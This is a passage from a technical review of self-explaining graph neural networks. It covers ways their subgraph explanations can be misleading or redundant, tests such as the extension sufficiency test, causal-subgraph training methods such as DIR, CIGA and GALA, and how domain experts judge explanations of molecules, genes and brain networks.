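This is consistent with Miao and colleagues' proof that the correct subgraph maximises the objective, because a useless subgraph can maximise it too. Suppose half the graphs contain a house and half a cycle, the motif determines the label, and every graph also has a green and a violet node. Selecting the motif provides one bit about the label and retains one bit about the graph, for a score of 1 − β. Selecting the green node in house graphs and the violet node in cycle graphs provides and retains the same amount of information, so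 it gets the same score.

The objective allows this because it measures the information in the *selected* subgraph. Selecting a violet node can reveal the label completely, even though the node's presence in the graph carries no information about the label.

Brain networks easily meet the anchor condition because every region is present in every person. If the classifier can tell the regions apart, an extractor could highlight one arbitrary region in every patient and another in every healthy volunteer. The model might diagnose new people accurately, and a neuroscientist could easily mistake the region highlighted in patients for a strong finding, even though the diagnosis depended on connections elsewhere. Genes on a shared protein network have the same property.

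### What happened in ordinary training

The theorem shows that these solutions exist, but training might never produce them. To test whether it does, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT and SMGNN with their usual objectives, choosing settings that encourage small explanations. They counted an explanation as rejected if they could reverse the model's prediction by changing only the parts of the graph outside the explanation.

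| Graphs | SMGNN: accuracy | SMGNN: explanations rejected | GSAT: accuracy | GSAT: explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 98.9% | 86.8% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Mutagenic compounds | 77.9% | 75.2% | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Sentences labelled by sentiment | 83.0% | 4.3% | 84.0% | 0.0% |

SMGNN highlighted green and violet nodes in the coloured graphs, but in the digits it highlighted background pixels. Its AUC for finding the digit was only 0.43, compared with 0.83 for GSAT. For the compounds, both models tended to highlight single atoms that carry little information about mutations, instead of meaningful chemical groups. SMGNN did well on the sentences, where it picked out emotional words.

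Although GSAT classified every coloured graph correctly, more than half of its explanations failed. Neither method was reliable across datasets. GSAT's extractor and classifier share one GNN, apart from their last layers. Researchers working on text had proposed this kind of sharing as a safeguard, but the results for the coloured graphs suggest that it is not enough.

The 86.8% for SMGNN is an average over training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so chance in training matters considerably. The settings probably matter too, since a weaker penalty on large explanations would reduce the incentive to use a single node as a code. These failure rates may therefore be higher than in typical use. Azzolin and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the training can produce such explanations deliberately, with little or no loss of accuracy.

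### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues rejected explanations using a measure of their own, the extension sufficiency test (EST):

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

*G*′ is any graph that contains the whole explanation and any part of the rest of *G*, and *d* measures the difference between two outputs. If *R* is sufficient for the prediction, adding or removing other parts of *G* should not change the output. For a classifier that outputs labels, an explanation fails if any *G*′ gets a different label.

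Suppose a graph has 11 red and 9 blue nodes, so the model with the colour code selects the green node and predicts "negative". The sufficiency version of fidelity deletes everything except the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, the colours are tied, so the extractor selects green again, the prediction stays the same, and the useless explanation passes. It also passes any test that only deletes edges, because deleting edges does not change the number of nodes of each colour. EST includes partial deletions, such as removing the red nodes and keeping everything else. Blue nodes then outnumber red ones, the prediction becomes "positive", and the explanation fails.

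The necessity version of fidelity doesn't help either. Removing the green node stops the extractor from sending its code, which may change the output and make the node look necessary to the decision.

Azzolin and colleagues compared the measures on models that they knew gave useless explanations. The table shows how many of these explanations each measure rejected for SMGNN, so higher is better.

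| Measure | What it changes | Red and blue nodes | Mutagenic compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid⁻ | Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12% | 59% |
| Fid⁺ | Deletes the explanation | 20% | 5% |
| RFid⁻ | Deletes random edges outside the explanation | 0% | 72% |
| Suf | Replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph | 0% | 99% |
| EST | Deletes any combination of parts outside the explanation | 48% | 96% |

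EST was the only one of these measures that never came close to zero in the comparisons, though it was not always the best. Suf did slightly better than EST on the compounds, but in a separate check it wrongly rejected explanations that contained all the relevant information.

Even EST missed about half of the useless explanations for the coloured graphs. Testing every possible *G*′ is infeasible, because 20 coloured nodes and the two extra ones give more than two million sets of nodes that include the green node. The researchers tried only 50 graphs for each explanation. Trying more raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, whereas the other measures either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%.

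More trials also increase the risk of false alarms. EST takes the largest change it finds, so each additional *G*′ can only make rejection more likely, even if the explanation is faithful. The output may change only because *G*′ is unusual, for example a molecule with half a ring missing. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. The 64.5% for GSAT on mutagenic compounds is therefore not an estimate of how many explanations were misleading. They also looked at individual examples.

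EST also cannot detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that contains everything relevant. If the explanation is the whole graph, the only possible *G*′ is the graph itself, so the explanation always passes. GSAT got its perfect result on the sentences this way, by selecting every word.

### Redundant parts

GSAT's selection of every word is an extreme example of a problem that Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. Models trained on the same data with different random starting weights can give different explanations, and the paper traces these differences to weak limits on the size of explanations. Once a model has selected the edges it needs, a weak limit leaves room for irrelevant ones, and which of them get high scores can be a matter of chance.

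Redundancy is hard to eliminate partly because graphs differ in how many edges determine the label. Suppose one molecule's label depends on three bonds and another's depends on twelve. A size limit that allows all twelve in the second molecule also allows nine irrelevant bonds in the first. Developers usually set the strength of the penalty that enforces the limit by checking accuracy on held-out data, and a few extra bonds may not reduce accuracy.

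Tai and colleagues recommend combining the scores of several independently trained models. This lowers the scores of irrelevant edges that score highly in only one or two models, while edges that every model needs keep their high scores. Using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one.

Fidelity measures do not solve the problem, because a subgraph can score well while including edges the prediction does not need. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GAT, which weights edges but has no penalty for explanation size. On mutagenic compounds, GAT's prediction changed in only 0.37% of cases when it received its own explanation as input. But the average edge score was 0.89, so the explanation included most of the molecule.

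A stronger penalty removes redundant edges but brings back the problem of the green and violet nodes. It can also make predictions less accurate. On graphs with a house or a cycle, accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81% when Tai and colleagues increased SMGNN's penalty, and the scores of important edges became less stable. An intermediate setting may work for a particular dataset, but it can't be chosen by accuracy alone, because a model can be accurate even when its explanations are far too large or entirely irrelevant.

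### Does the model select the same subgraph twice?

Another way to check a self-explaining GNN is to give it its own explanation as a new input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, call an explanation self-consistent if the extractor selects the same subgraph again:

$$e(e(G))=e(G).$$

The paper reports that existing models often fail this test, mostly because the scores of irrelevant edges change. Its remedy is to train the model as usual, then freeze the part that computes each node's numerical representation and fine-tune the rest with an extra penalty on the difference between the two explanations. In the paper's illustration, the explanations from five independently trained models became more alike after fine-tuning and closer to what human annotators had marked.

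Tai and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent. This holds only if faithfulness means more than preserving the prediction. On the graphs with a house or a cycle, GSAT always made the same prediction from its explanation as from the full graph, but the scores of some edges changed.

Self-consistency does not imply faithfulness either. If the model with the colour code receives only a green node, it finds a tie between red and blue and selects the green node again. The explanation is therefore self-consistent, but it does not show why the model made its decision.

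The 2026 paper by Tai, Liu and colleagues explains why the scores change. The extractor calculates an edge's score from the numbers at its two end nodes, and message passing makes those numbers depend on neighbouring edges. When the model reads its own explanation, the neighbouring edges have new weights, so the score can change too. The researchers suggest that some edges have scores that depend mainly on their own nodes and others have scores that depend mainly on their surroundings. They use the instability to correct the scores:

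$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\,(1-\eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big),$$

where *m* is an edge's score on the first pass, Δ*s* is the change on the second pass, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while another scores 0.90 and then 0.30. With η = 1, the first edge's corrected score is 0.78 and the second's is 0.36, so their order is reversed.

This correction improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations of four model types and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points of AUC, and required only 4–6% more computation. It reduces one kind of noise, but it would not remove a green node that scores 1 on both passes.

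### What remains of the case for this design

A self-explaining GNN has practical advantages. It learns to classify incomplete graphs during training, so they are less unusual inputs for it than for an ordinary GNN. It can also be about as accurate. Miao and colleagues found that GSAT classified the handwritten digits with 96.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary GNN of the same type. On MolHIV, a molecular dataset, GSAT had an AUC of 0.765 and the ordinary GNN had 0.767.

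The design cannot explain the extractor, which is itself a GNN that reads the entire graph. To learn why it selected a violet node, a user would need a post-hoc explainer or experiments on the input, as with any other trained GNN. The two-part structure guarantees only that the explanation is an intermediate step in the model's prediction.

The evidence is better for some tasks than for others. GSAT found the digits in the image graphs, where a connected shape determines the label and the model had learned to use it. In the coloured graphs, the label is positive when blue nodes outnumber red ones, and no small subgraph can express that comparison of totals. A rule such as "more blue than red" would explain the label much better than any set of highlighted nodes. For cases like this, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proposes a model with two channels, one that selects a subgraph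 and one that learns a readable rule. In its experiments, even a simple version recovered short rules and predicted at least as well as widely used self-explaining GNNs.

Researchers can look for signs that a self-explaining GNN encodes the label in its choice of subgraph by comparing how common the highlighted structure is in the original graphs of each class. If a group of atoms is equally common in toxic and harmless molecules, but the extractor highlights it only in toxic ones, the selection may encode the label. Brain networks always include every region, so researchers would have to compare a highlighted region's connections between patients and healthy people. Finding no difference would not prove that the selection encodes the label, because a structure can be relevant only in combination with others. But it would be a good reason to change the rest of the graph and see whether the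 prediction changes while the explanation stays the same.

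## Can training make a classifier choose the causal subgraph?

A self-explaining GNN can select any subgraph that correlates with the label in its training data, including one that does nothing to produce the label. Several research groups have tried to change the training so that the GNN selects only the part that determines the label. They test these methods mainly on artificial graphs, where they know which part determines the label.

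### A benchmark with a planted shortcut

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spurious-Motif, a set of 18,000 artificial graphs. Each graph joins a small motif (a cycle, a house or a shape called a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The label depends only on the motif, but in the training graphs cycles usually come with trees, houses with ladders, and cranes with wheels. Each motif has its usual base with probability *b*, and each of the other two with probability (1 − *b*)/2. In the test graphs, motifs and bases are paired at random, so *b* is 1/3.

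With *b* = 0.9, about 3,000 of the 9,000 training graphs contain a house. Of these, 2,700 have a ladder as their base, 150 a tree and 150 a wheel. A classifier that uses only the base and predicts "house" for every ladder is correct on 90% of the training graphs and 33% of the test graphs.

The base still provides less information about the label than the motif does (about 1.02 bits compared with 1.58), so an exact solution to the selection problem would choose the motif. But a GNN that has learned to recognise the bases already classifies nine out of ten training graphs correctly, and only the remaining tenth pushes it to learn the motifs.

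Apart from the shortcut, the test is difficult because its graphs are much larger than the training graphs, with 89 nodes on average instead of 25. Even when motifs and bases were unrelated in training, an ordinary GNN classified only 43.0% of the test graphs correctly. With *b* = 0.9, accuracy fell to 33.6%, which is no better than guessing.

### Recombining graphs

Wu and colleagues proposed a training method called DIR (Discovering Invariant Rationales), which tries to break the link between base and label.

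1. A GNN scores every edge. The highest-scoring edges (a quarter of them on Spurious-Motif) form the selected subgraph, and the others form the remainder.
2. Collect the remainders of all the graphs in a pool.
3. Pair each selected subgraph with remainders from other graphs, and keep the label of the graph that the selected subgraph came from.
4. One classifier predicts the label from the selected subgraph, and another predicts it from the remainder. For each label, multiply the first classifier's score by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the second classifier's score.
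5. For each remainder *s*, calculate *R<sub>s</sub>*, the average loss over the selected subgraphs paired with it. Adjust the GNN and the first classifier to reduce

$$\operatorname{mean}_s(R_s)+\lambda\operatorname{Var}_s(R_s).$$

6. After training, discard the second classifier and predict from the selected subgraph alone.

Suppose the selected subgraph is a house. The second classifier has learned to associate ladders with houses, so a ladder as the remainder supports the answer "house" and a tree counts against it. If the first classifier recognises houses reliably, the combined prediction is right with either remainder. If the first classifier's prediction is uncertain, the loss depends on the remainder, and the variance term penalises that variation. For example, average losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for three remainders have the same mean as three losses of 0.4, but with λ = 1 they add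 a penalty of 0.06.

With *b* = 0.9, DIR raised accuracy on the test graphs from 33.6% to 39.9%. Without the variance term it reached 37.1%, so more than half of the gain came from the recombination and the two-part design. The explanations were still poor, because on average only about one of the five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif. The rival methods did worse.

Wu and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set in which motifs and bases were unrelated. Such a set contains information about which pattern is the shortcut, so a researcher who doesn't know the mechanism of a disease cannot build one.

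Later comparisons were less favourable to DIR. In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it on their own version of the benchmark with a bias of 0.9. DIR classified 41.9% of the graphs correctly, compared with 49.6% for ordinary training. In *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) got 62.1% for DIR and 68.7% for ordinary training on a related benchmark. DIR's results varied by about nine percentage points between runs in both studies, so it may not be worse than ordinary training, but neither study found it to be better on these benchmarks.

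Recombination can also reinforce a mistake. If the GNN selects the ladder and treats the house as the remainder, step 3 pairs the ladder with cycles and cranes from other graphs and labels every pair "house". The ladder still predicts the label as well as before, but the motif no longer predicts it. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove this for a simple family of graphs with two labels in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*. In their example, the true motif disagrees with the label in 25% of the original graphs and in 50% of the recombined ones, which is chance level for two labels.

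### The same relation in every environment

DIR relies on an assumption that most methods of this kind share. An environment is a set of conditions under which part of the data arose, such as one hospital with its own scanner and patients. If *C* is the causal part of the graph and *Y* the label, then for any two environments *e* and *e*′,

$$P_e(Y\mid C)=P_{e'}(Y\mid C).$$

This assumption means that the causal subgraph predicts the label equally well in every environment. The Spurious-Motif dataset satisfies it by construction. A graph with a house always has the label "house", while a graph with a ladder has that label 90% of the time in training and a third of the time in testing. Some methods assume more. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) ignores noise and assumes that the causal subgraph completely determines the label.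 It also assumes that every kind of causal subgraph in the test data occurred in training.

Among patients, a real cause can fail this condition. Suppose gene D helps tumours spread, and one hospital gives a drug that blocks its effects. D's activity will predict metastasis less well there than elsewhere. The relation between the causes and metastasis would be the same at every hospital if the data included every direct cause, including the drug, but a protein network contains only genes.

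A correlate can also meet the condition. Gene E does nothing to spread the cancer, but D switches it on, so E may predict metastasis equally well at every hospital. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that if a spurious subgraph has the same relation to the label in all the training environments, no algorithm can distinguish it from the causal one, even with a record of which environment each graph came from. Edges strengthened by head movement could cause this problem in practice.

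### Two explanations of the same data

The problem is harder when the data do not record the environment. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features, which can stand for two brain edges. Each edge is strong or weak, and it "points to the right diagnosis" if it is strong in a patient or weak in a healthy person. Suppose there are 800 people, 400 from each of two hospitals.

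In one scenario, edge 1 contributes to the disorder and indicates the right diagnosis for 75% of people at both hospitals. Edge 2 is a consequence of the disorder and is right for 80% of people at hospital A and 90% at hospital B. In the other scenario, edge 2 contributes to the disorder and is right for 85% at both hospitals, while edge 1 is a consequence and is right for 80% at A and 70% at B. The table shows the expected number of people in each group.

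| Which edges are right | Edge 1 is the cause: A | Edge 1 is the cause: B | Edge 2 is the cause: A | Edge 2 is the cause: B | Both hospitals pooled, either scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 240 | 270 | 272 | 238 | 510 |
| Only edge 1 | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Only edge 2 | 80 | 90 | 68 | 102 | 170 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

We can tell which edge has a stable relation to the diagnosis if we know which hospital each person attended, but not from the pooled data alone, because the two scenarios produce identical pooled data. Any algorithm given only the pooled data will therefore choose the same edge in both scenarios and be wrong in at least one. More patients would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

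Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and Chen, Bian and colleagues prove one for graphs. Lin and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on images of coloured digits. In one dataset, the digit's shape had a stable relation to the label and its colour was spurious. In the other, these roles were reversed. EIIL, which tries to infer the environments from the data, classified 67.2% of test images correctly in the first dataset and 17.8% in the second. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is given the environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL succeeded on the first dataset because it has a built-in bias that happened to suit that dataset.

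### Extra assumptions

Researchers have proposed various assumptions to get around these results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal part varies no more among graphs with the same label than the spurious part does:

$$H(C\mid Y)\le H(S\mid Y),$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of variability, and *S* is the spurious part. Their method, CIGA, looks for the subgraph that graphs with the same label have most in common. This suits Spurious-Motif, where all the house graphs contain a house but only 90% contain a ladder. CIGA reached 63.4% on the version where DIR got 41.9%. They prove that it finds the right solution if the assumption holds, along with some technical conditions on how the graphs arise.

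But a correlate can be more consistent than a cause. A gene may raise the risk of metastasis without making it certain, while a protein that the spreading tumour releases is present in nearly every case. CIGA would select the protein. The same objection applies to the method of Yao and colleagues, which removes uninformative edges instead of trying to pick out the causal ones. It kept more of the motif than earlier methods, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that spurious edges strongly related to the label can survive.

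Chen, Bian and colleagues aim to handle both weak and strong correlates with a method called GALA. They assume that every spurious subgraph's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments, and that the causal and spurious parts are not equally variable within a class. GALA first trains an assistant model in the ordinary way, which should rely on the spurious part if that part is the better predictor. It then looks for what the graphs the assistant got right have in common with graphs of the same label that it got wrong. If the assistant relies on ladders, the house graphs it gets right mostly contain ladders and those it gets wrong contain trees or wheels, so the two groups have the house in common.

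In a test with three labels where the spurious part predicted the label better than the causal part, GALA classified 72.5% of graphs correctly. Accuracy was 42.7% with ordinary training, 43.6% with CIGA, and 39.0% with a later method that recombines graphs as DIR does. On six drug datasets, GALA's AUC was between 0.008 and 0.038 higher than that of ordinary training. These datasets have no known causal subgraph, so the gains do not show whether GALA selected one.

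Both scenarios in the table satisfy the two assumptions that Chen, Bian and colleagues say resolve the counterexample from Lin and colleagues. In each scenario, the spurious edge's relation to the diagnosis differs between the hospitals, and the two edges are never equally reliable. The pooled data are identical in both scenarios, so GALA must still fail in one of them. The theorem avoids this contradiction by also requiring that the spurious parts in the assistant's two groups be independent given the label. Whether the assistant's grouping meets this condition depends on which part is spurious, and we cannot determine that from the pooled data.

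Lin and colleagues instead infer the environments from additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. This is more promising for medical data, because the hospital and scanner are usually recorded. The method works only if the spurious relations differ between the inferred environments.

### Feeding the explanation back in

Two approaches from 2026 do not ask for environments. Cai and colleagues propose "self-reflection", which repeatedly gives a self-explaining GNN its own edge scores as input. If *F* is the part that scores edges and *Z*<sup>(*t*)</sup> contains the scores after round *t*, then

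$$Z^{(t)}=F\big(G\odot Z^{(t-1)}\big)\odot Z^{(t-1)}.$$

Each edge's score starts at 1 and is multiplied by the score it gets in each round, so it can never rise. An edge that gets 0.9 in two successive rounds ends at 0.81, while one that gets 0.6 and then 0.3 ends at 0.18. This procedure requires no further training. A second version also fine-tunes the GNN for self-consistency, much as Tai and colleagues do.

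They applied both versions to GSAT, the method that randomly drops edges during training. The table shows the results with GIN, a common type of GNN, along with figures for DIR. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33% and an edge AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Edge AUC, *b* = 0.5 | Edge AUC, *b* = 0.9 | Accuracy, *b* = 0.5 | Accuracy, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.78 | 0.49 | 45.5% | 39.9% |
| GSAT | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52.7% | 44.2% |
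| GSAT with self-reflection | 0.80 | 0.80 | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| GSAT with self-reflection and fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.80 | 54.1% | 42.5% |

When the shortcut was strongest, self-reflection clearly improved the ranking of the motif's edges but not the predictions. Results on other datasets were mixed. On MolBACE, a molecular dataset, fine-tuning lowered the AUC for predicting labels from 0.74 to 0.62.

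Self-reflection removes edges with unstable scores, and on this benchmark those edges were often outside the motif. Self-reflection adds no information about which relations would hold elsewhere, so the impossibility results still apply. A ladder whose edges score 1 in every round stays in the explanation, like the green node in the earlier example.

### Asking people to mark the relevant nodes

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, get the missing information from people. In their method, XIGL, annotators mark the nodes that the GNN should rely on. Training then adds this penalty to the usual loss:

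$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_j(1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

where *e<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if node *j* is relevant and 0 otherwise, and *s<sub>j</sub>* measures how sensitive the GNN's output is to that node. If the sensitivity is 3 for an irrelevant node and 1 for a relevant one, the fraction is 9/10. If the values are the other way round, it is 1/10.

Because marking nodes takes time, XIGL collects annotations in rounds and selects which graphs to show annotators. One strategy picks graphs where the sensitivity is concentrated on a few nodes, since neural networks tend to learn simple shortcuts first and may rely on them heavily. Other strategies pick graphs where the explanation is spread out or the prediction is uncertain.

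One test used 1,000 random graphs with one of two motifs attached. Every training graph also contained a purple or cyan node that revealed the label, but the test graphs did not. Without annotations, a GIN classified 52.9% of the test graphs correctly, which is close to guessing. With annotations for all the training graphs, it reached 74.2%. On images of digits with coloured patches, annotations raised the GIN's accuracy from 0.2% to 33.4%, but GraphSAGE, another type of GNN, did not improve.

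With annotations for less than a fifth of the training graphs, the GIN averaged 68.8% on the random graphs when XIGL randomly picked which graphs to annotate, and between 63.9% and 66.9% with the other strategies. Each average is over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 27 percentage points, so these results do not show which strategy is best.

The annotations in these tests came from the known motifs rather than from people, so they were always correct. Younesian and colleagues note that real users may not know the true cause but may still point out obvious shortcuts. They also warn that corrections may not help if the explanation does not reflect what the GNN uses. Sensitivity has this weakness because, in the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, it is zero for both groups although the output depends on them.

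### What "causal" means in these studies

In all these benchmarks, the causal subgraph is the part that sets the label in the dataset. Cai and colleagues call the motif "the true causal factor" because the program that generates the graphs assigns the label according to the motif. This is a real causal relation, since replacing the house with a cycle and rerunning the program would change the label, but it is a relation between two steps of a program that its designers wrote.

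A patient's brain network is a set of measurements, and a diagnosis of autism is not generated from 15 of its regions. The causes of the disorder may lie in genes or early development, which the graph does not contain. There may then be no subgraph that determines the label, apart from independent noise, as the method assumes, but a method that has to return a subgraph will still return one.

Wu and colleagues also assume that only one subgraph meets their condition and that it can be separated from the rest of the graph. They describe a case where separation fails. If a graph contains several houses, the label may depend on the houses while the spurious feature is how they connect, such as in a line or a ring. Cutting the ring to remove the spurious feature could also destroy some of the houses. Brain regions and genes that influence one another are likely to raise similar problems.

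The papers also use the language of experiments. The DIR paper calls its recombination an "intervention", but nobody observes the outcome afterwards. Step 3 copies the old label onto the new combination, which is correct only if the selected part is the cause. In an experiment on cells, a researcher who changed everything except the selected genes would have to observe whether the outcome stayed the same.

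Chemistry comes closer to the benchmarks, because a chemical group can be part of what makes a compound active, and chemists can synthesise the compound without it. But a compound that inhibits HIV replication does so by acting on something in the virus or the cell, and the molecular graph contains only the compound. Even a correct subgraph could therefore represent only the compound's part in the mechanism.

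## What can domain experts judge about a selected subgraph?

Chemists can test a highlighted group by making the compound without it, but they first have to recognise the highlighted atoms as a group. Experts can also judge whether a selected subgraph makes sense, and developers often report these judgements as evidence that an explanation is good. The strength of this evidence depends on how readable the subgraph is, what the experts were asked, and whether they said what they expected before seeing it.

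### What makes a subgraph readable

A readable subgraph consists of units that experts have names for and can act on. A chemist can do more with a high score for an amide group, which suggests a part to keep or replace, than with a high score for carbon atom number 14. Similarly, biologists think in terms of pathways and neuroscientists in terms of brain systems. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* suggests that some medicinal chemists might accept slightly less accurate predictions in return for hints about how to change a molecule.

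Experts also need to know the direction of an effect. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, describe SEAL, a GNN that divides a molecule into fragments, calculates a contribution *c<sub>i</sub>* for each, and adds them to a constant:

$$\hat y=b+\sum_i c_i .$$

If three fragments contribute +1.2, −0.3 and −0.8 to the predicted solubility, a chemist who wants a more soluble compound would start by replacing the third. But a fragment's contribution can include information about its neighbours, because messages still pass between fragments. SEAL has a penalty that reduces this, with strengths of up to 2, but the strength chosen for solubility was only 0.0001.

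Comparisons with other cases also help experts judge a subgraph. *MPGE* (2026) adds to the usual supporting subgraph a small deletion that would change the predicted class and example molecules for comparison. *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes contrastive and counterfactual explanations as often, though not always, easier to interpret than importance scores.

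### How the choice of units changes the picture

Atom scores can vary a lot within one functional group. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* shows a case where importance is concentrated on a single chlorine atom, and scores whole fragments instead of individual atoms.

Fragments do not always give more accurate explanations. On the B-XAIC benchmark, where simple rules determine the labels, SEAL found the indole structure with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the best other method. It scored 0.88 for single boron atoms, while four gradient-based methods scored 1.00. Boron often sits inside a larger fragment, and SEAL has to highlight all of it.

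*Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, 2026) uses fragments instead of atoms as the nodes of the graph. The fragments come from BRICS, a set of sixteen rules for cutting molecules at bonds that chemists know how to make. This reduces the graph of the drug celecoxib from 26 atoms to four fragments. The fragment version predicted better in 11 of 16 comparisons and the atom version in the other five, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either unit.

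They then checked whether the top-scoring fragment contained a structure that published research links to a drug's activity. For inhibitors of the enzyme BACE, a chemist would first name hydroxyethylamine, which 52% of the 148 test molecules contain. BRICS split this structure every time, so no fragment-level explanation could show it whole. A chemist who saw only the fragments might conclude that the GNN had not used it.

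An alternative is to score individual atoms and combine the scores within each fragment, but the ranking can depend on how we combine them. Suppose fragment A has three atoms that score +0.4 and three that score −0.3, and fragment B has two atoms that score +0.3. B ranks higher if we add the scores (0.6 against 0.3), but A ranks higher if we ignore the signs (2.1 against 0.6). We could also divide by the number of atoms. In the BACE data, the top fragment contained a known structure in 22% to 43% of molecules, depending on these choices. The figure was 28% for the GNN trained on fragments, and it would be 19% if fragments were chosen at random.

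The apparent success on BACE disappeared when Lopes Almeida and Pöhner scored the same explanations atom by atom. The median AUC for ranking atoms in known structures above other atoms was 0.47, slightly below chance.

### From edges and genes to systems and pathways

Brain networks and gene networks have too many parts to read one at a time, so researchers test whether the selected parts are concentrated in a known category. For genes, the usual test asks how surprising the overlap with a pathway is. If a network has *N* genes, *K* of them in the pathway, and the classifier selects *n*, the probability of at least *k* pathway genes by chance is

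$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i\ge k}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

For example, a random selection of 100 genes from a network of 6,888 would include, on average, about three genes from a pathway of 200. The probability of including nine or more is about 0.2%, but a researcher who tests 1,500 pathways of this size should expect three or four of them to reach that overlap by chance.

The formula also assumes that every set of 100 genes is equally likely to be selected. A method that grows a connected subnetwork violates this assumption because it favors genes whose proteins interact. Such genes often belong to the same pathway, so the selection can be "enriched" whatever the patients' outcomes were. Repeating the selection with shuffled outcomes gives a fairer comparison.

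Li, Segel and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of comparison for brain edges in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*. They predicted the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 edges and sorted the edges into 91 blocks, each covering the connections within one brain system or between two. They counted the edges with unusually large weights in each block, compared the count with the rest of the brain, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled ages. They needed the shuffling because large weights fell in much the same blocks even when the ages were random.

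The brain systems identified depended on which weights were used. The model's raw weights pointed to systems for attention and control, such as the dorsal attention network. After the conversion of Haufe and colleagues, which measures each edge's association with the prediction, some of these blocks of connections dropped out and others appeared, including those between auditory and visual areas. The blocks from the raw weights agreed better between two days of scanning than those from the converted weights (0.81 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect), although raw weights can reflect noise. A neuroscientist could probably explain why either set of systems should change with age.

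Li and colleagues also tried a common alternative, training a separate model on each block. Nearly every block predicted age better than it predicted shuffled ages, but none did better than the same number of edges drawn at random from elsewhere. A paper that tested only one system this way could truthfully report that the system predicts age, but readers might not suspect that almost any other system would too.

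Broad categories make it even easier to match a selected subgraph to earlier work. In the atlas used for the schizophrenia study, the default mode network is so large that 15 randomly chosen edges have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that an expert could connect to earlier work on that network.

### Studies with expert judges

*Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025) notes that few studies have asked people to evaluate GNN explanations, partly because the task requires expert knowledge. Some studies instead recruit people who know about GNNs. In *GnnXemplar* (2025), for example, the participants who compared written explanations with subgraphs all had a background in computer science or engineering.

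In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) acted as the experts themselves. Their method, GSPELL, uses a large language model to identify which of a node's neighbours support the prediction, based on the GNN's internal numbers for the node and its neighbours. They compared GSPELL with GNNExplainer on ten predictions per dataset. One researcher judged explanations for the topics of computer science papers in a citation network, and four judged explanations for the categories of Amazon products. They rated eight qualities from 1 to 5 without being told which method produced each explanation. The table shows some of the ratings alongside two automatic measures.

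| | Papers: GNNExplainer | Papers: GSPELL | Products: GNNExplainer | Products: GSPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Insightfulness | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Predictions preserved by the subgraph alone | 96.5% | 86.5% | 94.5% | 91.1% |
| Average number of nodes | 17.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

For the papers, GSPELL got higher ratings than GNNExplainer on seven of the eight qualities, but the largest difference, 0.5, is only about one standard error. For the products, GNNExplainer did better on five. Hiding the methods' names may not have kept the ratings blind, since the researchers could often have guessed which method had selected two papers and which had selected 18.

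The ratings also did not match the automatic measures. The single judge of the papers found GSPELL's explanations more trustworthy than GNNExplainer's, although GSPELL's preserved the GNN's prediction less often. GNNExplainer may have done better on that measure because its subgraphs were larger. Whatever the reason, the judge could not tell from a list of papers whether the GNN had relied on them.

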